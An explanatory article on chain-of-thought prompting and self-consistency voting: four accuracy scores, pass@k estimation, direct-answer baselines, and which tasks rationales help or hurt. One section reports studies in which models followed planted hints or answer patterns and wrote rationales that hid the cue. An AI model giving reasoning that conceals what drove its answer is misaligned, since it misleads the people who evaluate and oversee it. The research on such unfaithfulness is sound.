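# Chain-of-thought prompting with self-consistency sampling in measuring language model accuracy

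## What the method is and which scores it produces

Chain-of-thought prompting with self-consistency sampling is a procedure for getting answers from a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. An evaluator asks the model to write out some reasoning before its final answer, collects several replies to the same question with some randomness in the sampling, and takes the most common final answer as the model's answer. Researchers at Google published both parts of the procedure in 2022. Some people use it to get the best answer they can from a model, and others use it to measure how good the model is. These aims call for different scores, so one model can have several correctly computed accuracies on the same questions.

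### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with known correct answers, and *accuracy* is the share of those questions that a model gets right. Most of the early work on this method uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The *prompt* is the text that the evaluator gives the model, including the question and any instructions or worked examples. Researchers call a prompt with a few worked examples "few-shot" and a prompt without any "zero-shot".

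Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it has to pick one. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. It yields one output per prompt, nearly the same on every run ("nearly" because tiny numerical differences between runs can tip a close choice). The alternative is to draw the next token at random in line with the probabilities, and the *temperature* T sets how random the draw is. If the model gives token v a raw score z, the probability of drawing it is

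$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, their probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

A *rationale*, or chain of thought, is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *Direct answering* means asking for the final answer with no rationale. With or without a rationale, the evaluator needs a rule for *answer extraction*, which means finding the answer in the model's output and putting it in a standard form, so that "18", "18.0" and "eighteen dollars" count as the same.

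*Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model to show what it can do. Asking for a rationale and taking a vote among sampled answers require little effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's list that includes more demanding methods, such as further training on the task, teams of cooperating models and access to software tools. The same model can perform very differently on the same task under different elicitation, which is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to list the methods they used. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

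Developers train a *reasoning model* to write a long rationale by default. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained such a model on thousands of examples of a conversational thinking process, improved that process with reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), and then added further rounds of training on both reasoning and other tasks. Evaluators don't need to ask these models for a rationale, but they do need to take steps to get a direct answer. According to *Light-R1* (2025), people commonly sample from these models at a temperature of 0.6, and the models generally do better that way than under greedy decoding.

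### Where the method came from

Before chain-of-thought prompting, researchers had trained models to write intermediate steps, but the training needed large sets of good rationales, which take a lot of work to write. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) avoided this training in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a handful of worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, a chain of thought and an answer, and the model continued the pattern by writing a chain of thought for the new question. They used one set of eight hand-written examples for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. They compared this method with direct answering, which they called standard prompting, where the worked examples contain only questions and answers.

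Chain-of-thought prompting can also work without worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question to make the model write out a rationale. They then gave the question and rationale back to the model with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the answer from the text that followed. On arithmetic, this was less accurate than prompting with good worked examples, but on the harder benchmarks it was far more accurate than direct answering. It also needed no new examples for a new task. The extraction rule was crude: the program took the first number, so it read "probably 375 and 376" as 375.

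Both groups used greedy decoding, which gave them one rationale per question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the prompts of Wei's group but sampled 40 rationales per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and took the most common final answer. This beat the single greedy rationale on nearly every benchmark they tried. They hypothesized that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, while wrong routes are less likely to lead to the same answer. When a model's wrong rationales do tend to agree, voting does not help. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, letters or yes or no, so it does not suit essays, since two good essays on the same subject will not match.

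### The duck-egg problem

Wang and colleagues introduce their method with a word problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Each day she eats three for breakfast, bakes four into muffins for her friends, and sells the rest for $2 each. The task is to calculate her daily earnings. She has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left to sell, so the correct answer is $18.

Under direct answering, the model writes only a number. Suppose, hypothetically, that it writes 26. Janet would make $26 if she baked no muffins, so the model may have left the muffins out of its calculation, but we can't tell from the number alone.

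In the example, the model writes a rationale under greedy decoding and answers 14 dollars. That is the price of the seven eggs Janet keeps, but the question was about the nine she sells. The rationale did not prevent the error, but a reader can look through it for the mistake. Rerunning the prompt under greedy decoding will not help, because the model will very probably write the same thing.

The evaluator then raises the temperature and samples three rationales, whose final answers are 18, 26 and 18. One of the two correct rationales subtracts the breakfast eggs, gets nine and multiplies by 2. The program that counts the votes discards the reasoning, keeps the three final answers, and returns the correct one, 18, by two votes to one.

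The count does not use the correct answer, so an ordinary user without an answer key could take the same vote. An evaluator uses the key only afterwards, to measure how often the vote is right.

### Four scores

Let a benchmark have N questions, and let $y_i$ be the correct answer to question i. For each question, the evaluator extracts the answer $d_i$ from a direct reply and the answers $a_{i1}, \dots, a_{in}$ from n sampled replies with rationales. Of these n answers, $c_i$ are correct. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

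The **direct score** is accuracy under direct answering, in the early papers with greedy decoding and one reply per question:

$$\text{direct} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[d_i = y_i]$$

The **single-sample score**, often written pass@1, is the expected accuracy of one sampled reply:

$$\text{single-sample} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{c_i}{n}$$

Averaging the scores of n sampled replies estimates the accuracy of a single reply with less noise than scoring only one. *N-GRPO* (2026) averages over 32 replies per question, and DeepSeek used 64 for its reasoning model. The evaluator decides separately what counts as correct. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, a judge checks each reply against a list of criteria, and a reply that supplies two of three required facts scores zero.

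The **majority-vote score**, written maj@n or cons@n, is accuracy when the most common of the n answers counts as the answer. The name is a little misleading, since a plurality is enough: three votes out of ten win if no other answer gets three. Ties need a rule. Let $W_i$ be the set of answers that share first place on question i. Then

$$\text{majority-vote} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_i \in W_i]}{|W_i|}$$

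A correct answer in a two-way tie earns half a point, the average it would earn if a coin flip broke the tie. Without ties, the score is the plain count that *RAST* (2025) uses. The tie rule comes from *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026), which tested small models on identifying what an ambiguous name such as "Mercury" refers to in a sentence. Its formula does not count a reply with no readable answer as a vote. When the paper's system has to choose one answer, however, it breaks ties by the order in which the samples arrived, so "majority vote" can follow two slightly different rules even within one paper.

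The **any-correct score**, written pass@n, is the share of questions on which at least one of the n replies is right:

$$\text{any-correct} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_i \geq 1]$$

Here are all four on an invented benchmark of five questions, with five sampled replies to each.

| Question | Correct answer | Direct answer | Sampled answers | Share correct | Winner of the vote | Any correct? |
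|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 5/5 | 40 (right) | yes |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 7, 9, 7, 7, 5 | 3/5 | 7 (right) | yes |
| 3 | 25 | 40 | 25, 30, 25, 20, 35 | 2/5 | 25 (right) | yes |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 16, 16, 12, 16, 16 | 1/5 | 16 (wrong) | yes |
| 5 | 90 | 60 | 60, 60, 45, 60, 80 | 0/5 | 60 (wrong) | no |

The direct answer is right on two of the five questions (1 and 4), for a direct score of 40%. Eleven of the 25 sampled replies are right, for a single-sample score of 44%. The vote is right on three questions, or 60%, and at least one sampled reply is right on four questions, or 80%.

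On question 3, two correct replies out of five are enough to win the vote, because the other three all give different wrong answers. On question 4, voting lowers the chance of a right answer from one in five with a single sample to zero. *Agreement* is the share of samples that give the most common answer. On question 4 it is 4/5, higher than on either of the two questions where voting raised the score. *Headroom* is the accuracy that a model still has to gain, or one minus its single-sample score. Here the headroom is 56%.

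The number of samples belongs to the name of the score. An evaluator who has n replies can also estimate what a smaller number, k, would have given, by averaging over every way of choosing k replies from the n. For the any-correct score, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the result in closed form:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

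The fraction is the share of k-sized subsets that contain no correct reply. On question 4, there are 10 ways to choose two replies from five, and 6 of them leave out the single correct one, so the question scores 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The other questions score 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0, and averaging all five gives an any-correct score of 60% for two samples. When k is 1, the formula gives the single-sample score of 44%.

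Computing $1-(1-p)^k$ from the observed success rate p gives a biased estimate, as Chen and colleagues show. On question 4 the result is 0.36, which is too low, because the formula is for draws in which each reply is put back before the next, so the same wrong reply can be drawn twice. In their own measurements, Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate scores for k up to 100.

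The vote has no such simple formula, so Haffoudhi and colleagues compute its expected accuracy by going through all the subsets. For question 3, there are ten possible votes of three. Three contain both correct replies and score a full point each. Six contain one correct reply and two different wrong ones, and each scores a third of a point for the three-way tie. One contains no correct reply and scores zero. The total is 5 points out of 10, or 0.5, compared with 0.4 for one sample and 1 for the full vote of five. A vote of two costs more than a single sample but has the same expected accuracy, because the vote returns the shared answer if the two replies agree and picks one at random if they differ.

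### What each score means to a user

The direct score is relevant to someone who asks a model for an answer without reasoning and reads one reply. The single-sample score is relevant to someone who lets the model reason first and reads one reply. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this score as reflecting what a user would experience from a single query. The majority-vote score is relevant to someone who is willing to generate n replies but cannot tell which are correct.

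The any-correct score applies to a user who can check every reply and keep a good one. A programmer with automatic tests, for example, can run a hundred candidate programs and keep whichever passes, which was the setting Chen's group had in mind. One version of their model solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single sample. With 100 samples for each, at least one passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. When the group didn't run the tests and instead chose the sample with the highest average probability per token, the figure was 44.5%, so most of the gain from 100 samples depended on being able to check them.

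For a user who cannot check the answers, the any-correct score is an upper limit on accuracy, because no way of choosing among the n replies can succeed on a question where all of them are wrong. The gap between this limit and the score from a vote varies with the model and the task; in the five-question example it is 20 points. Guessing also raises the any-correct score. A program that picks at random among four options will choose the right one at least once in ten tries on 94% of questions, without knowing any of the answers. The GRPO study stops at 32 samples on the ground that larger numbers give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct solution by luck.

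### What the rationale changes and what the vote changes

A model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, including those it has already written. If it is asked to write a rationale before its answer, it predicts the answer from text that includes the rationale, and may give a different answer than it would have given directly.

The majority vote is taken after the model has generated all its replies. It doesn't add to or correct the reasoning in them, and it can only return an answer that appears in at least one sample. An evaluator who has saved the replies can compute the single-sample, majority-vote and any-correct scores without calling the model again, but the direct score needs a separate run.

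Temperature affects what the model writes, and the best setting depends on the score. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for the single-sample score and 0.8 for the any-correct score with 100 samples, since more varied replies make it more likely that one of them is right. Isolating the effect of voting therefore requires comparing the voted score with the single-sample score at the same temperature. Wang and colleagues compared the voted score with that of a single greedily decoded rationale, so the gains they report combine the effect of voting with the effect of switching to sampling.

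## Asking for a rationale before the answer

Before counting votes, an evaluator has to get the model to reason at a point where the reasoning can affect the answer. This means deciding whether to include worked examples, where to put the rationale, how long it may be and what form the final answer takes. Each decision can change a score by tens of percentage points (from here on, "points"). How much a rationale helps also depends on the task, the model and the direct-answer score used as the baseline.

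### Worked examples or a bare instruction

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, on GSM8K. It solved 10.4% of the problems when answering directly, 40.7% when prompted with "Let's think step by step", and 48.7% when given the eight worked examples from Wei's group. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, the three figures were 17.7%, 78.7% and 93.0%.

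Examples help only if they suit the task. When Kojima's group placed multiple-choice commonsense examples before the MultiArith problems, accuracy was 27.0%, far lower than with the instruction alone. Accuracy also depends on who writes the rationales. Wei and colleagues had several people write rationales for the same examples. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, one person's rationales led to 99.6% accuracy and another's to 71.4%. For the task of reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers couldn't write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

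A bare instruction avoids these problems, but its wording also affects accuracy. Of the 16 sentences Kojima's group tried on MultiArith, "Let's think step by step" did best. Shortening it to "Let's think" reduced accuracy to 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as adding no sentence.

Worked examples have since lost most of their advantage. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that prompts with and without examples performed similarly on the models of that year. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) surveys published claims, including a 2025 finding that worked rationales add nothing for strong models and DeepSeek's report that examples consistently made its reasoning model worse. An instruction without examples is therefore a sensible default for a current model.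 Examples remain useful for showing the answer format. In one experiment by Ariel's group, five examples with answers but no rationales raised the share of replies in the required format from 56% to 99%.

### Why the rationale has to come first

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it helps to write down intermediate results first. In the duck-egg problem, a model that has written "9 eggs left" only has to multiply 9 by 2, while a model that must start with the answer has to do both the subtraction and the multiplication before it writes anything. A rationale added after the answer comes too late to change it.

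Experiments on models' internal states fit this account. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) gave models multi-step arithmetic and trained probes, which are small programs that try to read a value from a model's internal state. The probes became accurate for each intermediate value a few tokens before the model wrote it, so the models were apparently working out the values as they went along rather than settling on an answer and then writing steps to fit. The written values seem to work like variables in a computer program, according to *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025). Their presence matters more than their form, although a model fails if the steps are too compressed.

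Wei and colleagues tested whether rationales help because they come before the answer, along with two other explanations. The table gives the accuracy of Google's LaMDA on GSM8K, on an easier collection of word problems called MAWPS, and on a task of joining the last letters of two words.

| What the examples in the prompt contained | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
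| Rationale, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer, then rationale | 6.1% | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| A row of dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 7.2% |
| An equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | not tested |

Examples with the rationale after the answer did not help, which suggests that a rationale does more than remind the model of relevant knowledge. The dots, which gave the model extra tokens and so extra computation but no written reasoning, did not help either. Equations helped on MAWPS, where many problems take only one or two steps, but not on GSM8K, where the researchers thought the wording was too hard to turn directly into an equation.

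A model asked to reason before answering may still answer first. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), GPT-4 was told to reason step by step but sometimes gave its reasons after its score, or gave none. Explicitly requiring the reasons first corrected the order, though the scores were still worse than without a rationale. An evaluator should therefore check where the answer appears in the saved replies. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) proposes adding a rationale after the answer to improve models that do not reason first, which takes little extra compute. Among models that already reasoned before answering, the most capable gained little from the added rationale or got slightly worse.

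### Length limit and answer format

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens in a reply. A reply that reaches the cap often has no final answer and counts as wrong, so a low cap can make a model look less able than it is. Ariel and colleagues ran eight models with their built-in reasoning switched on and a cap of 30,720 tokens. Average accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 85.5%. Cutting the same outputs at 3,072 tokens lowered it to 51.7%. Even the higher cap cut off 12.8% of the replies. Evaluators should set the cap high enough that few replies reach it, and publish the share that do.

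Accuracy tends to rise with the length of the reasoning, reach a peak and then fall, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work in which the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. Some of the apparent harm from length may come from question difficulty, since models write more on harder questions. To separate the effects of length and difficulty, an evaluator has to vary the length on the same questions.

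The phrase used to extract the final answer can make a rationale appear to improve accuracy when it doesn't. Kojima's group tested two such phrases on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. With a phrase chosen to suit the format, the model scored 12.7% without a rationale and 54.8% with one, an apparent gain of 42 points. With the plain phrase "The answer is", it scored 54.3% without a rationale and 52.3% with one. Guessing gets about half of such questions right, so the 12.7% score suggests a failure to extract the model's answers rather than a failure of the model.

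Recent models still have this problem. Ariel and colleagues asked for the final answer in a box and scored the replies twice, once strictly and once with a program that also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Human raters read a sample of 215 answers that only the lenient program had accepted and judged 98.1% of them correct. One large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 direct replies on GSM8K. Strict scoring would have marked nearly all of those replies wrong and inflated the apparent benefit of a rationale.

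### Which tasks gained in the early evidence

Wei and colleagues saw gains only in large models. On GSM8K, asking for a rationale first raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), from 17.9% to 56.9%. The accuracy of the version with 8 billion parameters fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and small models generally produced fluent but illogical rationales. Easy problems also left little room for improvement. On problems that take a single step, the largest model scored 94.1% with or without a rationale.

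Sprague and colleagues later studied which kinds of task benefit from a rationale. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 research conferences and found 110 that compared a rationale with direct answering, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain in accuracy with a rationale was 14.2 points for manipulating symbols, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. For all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a rationale and 56.1% without.

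The group then ran its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, using greedy decoding. The largest gain for any model from asking for a rationale was 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes. On most tests of commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension, the two prompts gave nearly the same accuracy. In the non-mathematical categories, the gain was statistically significant for 59 of 182 model-dataset pairs. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects including mathematics, and a harder version of it.

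To find the source of the MMLU gains, the group sorted the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. This is good evidence that the gain comes from calculation, but it is less useful for deciding in advance which questions need a rationale, because the equals sign may appear only in the rationale itself.

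A further experiment separated planning a solution from carrying it out. The models turned each mathematics problem into a short Python program and each logic problem into formal statements. They then either answered immediately or worked through the plan step by step, or ordinary software ran the plan for them. For many models and datasets, most of the gain came from working through the steps, and little came from having a plan. The software usually did better still. So a rationale mainly helps a model keep track of a calculation, and when the evaluator allows tools, a calculator or code interpreter may do this better.

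### Average accuracy and always-correct accuracy

In June 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested whether the step-by-step instruction was still worth using. For *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, they used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked every question 25 times under each of three conditions. In one, the prompt ended with "Think step by step." In another, it ended with "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." In the default condition, they added neither instruction and also dropped their answer-format requirement.

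Each question was asked 25 times to measure both a model's average accuracy and the share of questions it got right every time. Among the five non-reasoning models, asking for a rationale first raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. The share of questions answered correctly every time rose by 10.1 points for Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o, but it fell for the other three models, including a drop of 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

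Both results can hold because even rare errors can sharply lower the always-correct score. Suppose a model gets a certain question right every time when it answers directly, but only 96% of the time when it gives a rationale first. Its average accuracy on that question falls by only 4 points, but its chance of being right 25 times in a row falls from 100% to $0.96^{25}$, or about 36%. A rationale can thus raise average accuracy by helping with hard questions, while lowering the always-correct score by introducing occasional mistakes on easy ones. Someone who needs the same correct answer every time may be better off with direct answering, even if its average accuracy is lower.

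For reasoning models the instruction made little difference. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose always-correct score dropped by 13.1. Because these models reason before answering anyway, the figures measure the effect of adding the instruction rather than the value of reasoning itself.

The step-by-step instruction increased response time by 35% to 600% (5 to 15 seconds) for non-reasoning models and by 20% to 80% (10 to 20 seconds) for reasoning models. In the default condition, many models already wrote some reasoning without being asked. Meincke and colleagues conclude that asking these models for a rationale changed little, while demanding a direct answer could lower their accuracy.

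### Tests on newer models

Small models now benefit from giving a rationale as well. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 25 tasks. A rationale raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 69%, and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 52% to 77%, though it lowered accuracy on some tasks. The researchers also adjusted each model's internal state once, just before it answered. This raised accuracy to 85% and 86% with a tenth of the tokens, so models can reach the right answer without long written reasoning. The method can't replace rationales in practice, because the researchers built a separate adjustment for each question, using internal states that they already knew led to the correct answer.

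The largest recent gains are on tasks that involve keeping track of many items. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested models on tasks such as finding the record at a given position in a long text. A Qwen model's accuracy on this task rose from 13% without reasoning to 98% with it, and a Gemma model's rose from 26% to 78%. On counting the records in a category, the gains were 64 and 31 percentage points, respectively. The runs with and without reasoning also used different instructions and token limits, which may account for part of the difference. These are not mathematics problems in the usual sense, but they fit Sprague's explanation because the model has to carry out many small steps and keep a running result.

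Other tasks show no such benefit. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests character-level operations on text, Gemma4-31B performed almost identically with and without reasoning on four tasks it had nearly mastered. Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when the prompt contained one worked example. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, extended reasoning helped on questions about what a speaker meant, where a literal reading is misleading, but hurt on some trick questions where the model's first answer was right.

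### Tasks that rationales make worse

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for a way to predict such failures. Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they think aloud. Liu's group expected rationales to harm a model on these tasks if the reason people do worse also applied to the model. They chose six tasks, three where they thought the reason applied to models and three where they thought it did not.

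One of the three tasks was learning an artificial grammar. The model was given 15 strings of letters produced by hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. Over 4,400 problems, GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when it gave a rationale first. Seven of the other eight comparisons also showed a loss. In the largest, OpenAI's o1-preview with its built-in reasoning scored 36.3 points below GPT-4o without a rationale. Because that comparison is between two different models, GPT-4o's loss of 23.1 points is better evidence about the effect of the rationale.

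Another task was to recognize a face among five that all matched the same verbal description. The small differences between such faces are hard to put into words. When asked for a rationale first, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. The other five models also did worse, though one model's drop was not statistically significant.

In the third, the model learned labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique color identified it exactly. GPT-4o took an average of 2.9 rounds to label all ten correctly when it answered directly and 12.5 when it gave rationales first. The researchers think the rationales led it to rely on the general rule instead of the correct labels already in its prompt.

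On the other three tasks, Liu's group found no general harm. Rationales raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions between statements from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset. They made no significant difference to judging the water level in tilted cups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at choosing the best of four apartments from long descriptions rose from 81% to 95% when the best one stood out clearly. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest apartment choices, but this was due to the answer format, as the model often gave no final answer after reasoning.

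The comparison with people can help identify tasks where asking for a rationale lowers accuracy, but not all of them. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found that a single rationale could lower accuracy on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The only reliable way to check a new task is to run a small pilot with both prompts.

### Rationales that justify a biased answer

A rationale can also mislead an evaluator about why a model made an error. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and justified it in their rationales without mentioning the pattern.

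Later work found the same kind of omission in reasoning models. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes a study in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen it. When a model's answers indicated that it had followed the hint, they checked whether its rationale mentioned the hint. Claude's rationale mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The models could follow these hints without any reasoning, so the rates may differ on tasks where the model needs its rationale to reach an answer.

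Multiple-choice options can act as a hint. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on questions about what other people believe or intend, reasoning models often worked backward from the listed options to justify one of them. Making a model reason first and then match its conclusion to the options reduced the problem.

A persuasive rationale is weak evidence about what produced an answer. Wei's group read 50 rationales that had led LaMDA to a correct answer and found 48 logically sound, but even a sound argument may leave out a cue that influenced the model's answer. To detect a cue's influence, the evaluator has to change the prompt, by removing a suggested answer, shuffling the options or varying the position of the right answer in the examples, and see whether the model's answers change.

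### A fair direct-answer baseline

The gain from asking for a rationale is the score with a rationale minus the score for a direct answer, so any error in the direct-answer score also affects the gain. Many models write out some reasoning even when the evaluator asks only for an answer. The survey by Ariel's group includes 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer baseline, and evaluators took steps to prevent this in only four of them.

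The group compared two kinds of baseline. For the *requested* baseline, they told the model to give only its final answer. For the *forced* baseline, they wrote the start of the answer in the model's reply and let it add at most 16 tokens, too few for much reasoning. They tested 29 open-weight models, each with 24 versions of the prompt.

On both GSM8K and MATH-500, an average of 43% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens. Roughly two thirds of a sample of these long answers contained a step of reasoning, while almost none of the short ones did. On MATH-500, the long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for answers with a requested rationale on the same questions. The "direct" score therefore already included much of the benefit of reasoning.

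Let C be a model's accuracy with a rationale, F its accuracy under the forced baseline, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers score like those with a rationale and short ones like forced answers, then

$$\text{gain over the requested baseline} \approx (1-w)(C-F)$$

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the 36 models the group tested, shows the size of the effect. With its reasoning mode switched off, 79% of its requested answers on MATH-500 were long. A rationale raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced baseline, so the formula predicts a gain of about 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points over the requested baseline, and the measured gain was 2.7. A reader who saw only the 2.7-point gain would conclude that the model hardly needs to reason in writing.

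In about one in five pairs of models, changing the baseline also changed which model gained more. The formula corrected many of these reversals in mathematics but failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where a long reply is often just a long name.

A stricter instruction helps only partly. The 29 models still gave long answers a third of the time when told not to show any working "under any circumstances". Giving five examples with answers alone worked better, reducing the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. This suggests that the answer-only examples in Wei's original comparison made a better baseline than a simple request does.

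Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that the difficulty of getting a model to answer without reasoning depends on the type of question. With reasoning switched off, models usually answered yes-or-no questions with the answer alone, but they almost never did so on open-ended mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. The table gives the average accuracy of four models, three from Qwen and one from DeepSeek, under increasingly strict controls.

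| Type of question | Reasoning mode off | Also told to give no reasoning | Reply started for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

The scores in the right-hand column reflect more than the absence of reasoning. Some replies broke the format or put reasoning inside the answer box, and Lei's group counted only the first boxed answer, even if the model corrected itself later. Writing the start of a model's reply for it can also raise accuracy. Ariel and colleagues found that one Qwen model scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for an answer and 50.7% when they began its reply, though it wrote little reasoning in either case.

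The choice of baseline should depend on the purpose of the measurement. An evaluator deciding whether to add a rationale to a product that now asks for bare answers should use the product's current request as the baseline, including any reasoning the model writes anyway. The forced baseline is better suited to studying what written reasoning contributes, provided that the evaluator checks for broken replies. In both cases, the two conditions should share the same questions, the same sampling settings and an extraction rule that works equally well on both kinds of reply. The published result should give the exact wording of the request and the share of direct answers that were long, which can be counted without an answer key.

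With many reasoning models, the evaluator has less control over whether a rationale comes before the answer. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer allow reasoning to be switched off. A short visible answer from such a model may follow a long hidden rationale, so the evaluator has to check the number of reasoning tokens as well as the length of the reply. If the model always reasons and the evaluator can't write the start of its reply, the evaluator may be unable to get a true direct score. The evaluator can still compare a low reasoning setting with a high one, as Lei and colleagues did with Gemini-3-Flash, whose lowest setting was "minimal". That comparison measures the value of additional reasoning and should be labeled that way.

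## Sampling several rationales and counting the answers

If a prompt gets the model to reason before answering, the evaluator can sample several replies and choose the most common final answer. Small decisions about how to sample and count can change which answer is chosen.

### The procedure

Once the prompt is fixed, the evaluator does the following for each question:

1. Set a temperature above zero, along with any limit on which tokens the model may draw.
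2. Send the same prompt n times, without showing the model its earlier replies.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply, and record which replies have none.
4. Put the answers in a standard form, so that equivalent answers match.
5. Count how many replies gave each answer.
6. Return the answer with the highest count, using a fixed rule for ties.

The samples have to be independent. Software that reuses stored replies or restarts from the same random seed can return n copies of one text. Checking the saved replies for duplicates can catch this.

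If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the extracted answers, the vote returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a]$$

which is the answer a that the largest number of replies gave. Each answer's share of the votes estimates its total probability over all the rationales r that could lead to it:

$$P(a \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid \text{question})$$

An example from Wang and colleagues shows why this sum can favor a different answer than greedy decoding. Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and one 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between them. Under greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. One sampled rationale calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and calculated 45 − 20 = 25. Suppose the greedy rationale has a probability of 20% and the other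 two have 15% each. Greedy decoding returns 40, but 25 has a total probability of 30%, so a vote over enough samples returns 25 unless another answer has a higher total.

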